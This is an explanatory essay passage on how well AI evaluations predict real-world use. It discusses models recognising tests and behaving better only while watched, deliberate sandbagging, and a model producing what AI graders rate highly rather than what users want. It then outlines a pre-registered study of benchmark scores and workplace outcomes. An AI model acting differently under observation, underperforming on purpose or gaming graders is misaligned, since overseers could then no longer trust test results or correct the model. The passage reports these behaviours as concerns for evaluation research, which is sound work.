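METR's progress report states that AI systems are typically aware when people are testing them, can choose to behave better, and do so. Tests may therefore not show how these systems will behave in real work. Driving tests have a similar problem. An examiner can learn that a driver is able to steer, but not how fast the driver will go when alone, because the driver may keep to the speed limit only while the examiner is in the car.

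Tests of whether a model will take harmful actions provide evidence about its conduct rather than its ability. Good behaviour in these tests may partly reflect the model's recognition that it is being tested, and this problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in an evaluation.

Ability scores could be wrong for the same reason if a model sandbagged, meaning it deliberately gave worse answers in a test. METR raises this possibility and has improved its automatic monitors for catching it. But better behaviour in tests doesn't prove that models hide their skills, because a model might recognise every mathematics test and still solve each problem as well as it can.

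Recognising a test could also raise a model's ability score. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The score would then overstate how well the model does in real use, even though it had hidden nothing. Sandbagging and weak elicitation both make scores too low, but they need different remedies. Better tools help a model that is trying to do well, but a sandbagging model might use them to fail more convincingly.

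Testers could give a model the same task, with the same tools and information, in an obvious test and in a realistic copy of a workplace. If the model finished the work equally well in both but broke more rules in the realistic version, recognizing the test would have affected its conduct but not its measured ability. METR is considering realistic simulations but isn't sure that anyone can make them convincing enough. It is also exploring how to detect when a model reasons about being tested and how companies could investigate real incidents.

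### What a proper predictive study would need

Most of these studies compare a score with an outcome that researchers chose or measured afterwards, which lets them pick an outcome that fits. Epoch AI has begun recording forecasts in advance instead. In its earlier, smaller trial, researcher Anson Ho tested AI on his own tasks and made dated forecasts that readers can check later. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to two websites, where the AI had trouble with the footnotes. Ho gave a 10% chance that an AI would complete the whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

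A larger study could do the same for test scores:

1. Researchers record each model's scores on several tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, GDPval and METR's time horizon, before anyone uses the models in the study.
2. They publish a prediction for each model and kind of work, along with the outcomes they will count. These might be the share of work accepted without changes, total staff hours including corrections, and faults found within six months.
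3. Several organisations, including a hospital, a law firm and a software company, assign models to whole teams at random. Some teams use no AI. Counting each team's total output prevents people from keeping their fastest tasks out of the study, and gives credit for running agents in parallel.
4. People who don't know which model a team used judge the finished work.
5. The researchers repeat the measurements over a year, to separate lasting limits from the time that people need to adapt.

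The study would need many models with a wide range of ability. With six, an observed correlation of 0.7 between scores and results would have a 95% interval from about −0.26 to 0.96, so the study could hardly distinguish a useless test from an excellent one. With 40 models, the interval would run from 0.50 to 0.83. Few organisations could try 40 models, but several could share the work if they all tried a few of the same models.

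The researchers should then predict results at organisations whose data they haven't used, and compare those predictions with ones based only on each model's release date. If a general index predicted best at nearly every organisation, employers could rely on it to choose a system. If a test of legal work predicted results at law firms but not at hospitals, employers would need tests close to their own work. If no test predicted results better than the release date did, employers would learn more by trying each new model on a few of their own tasks.
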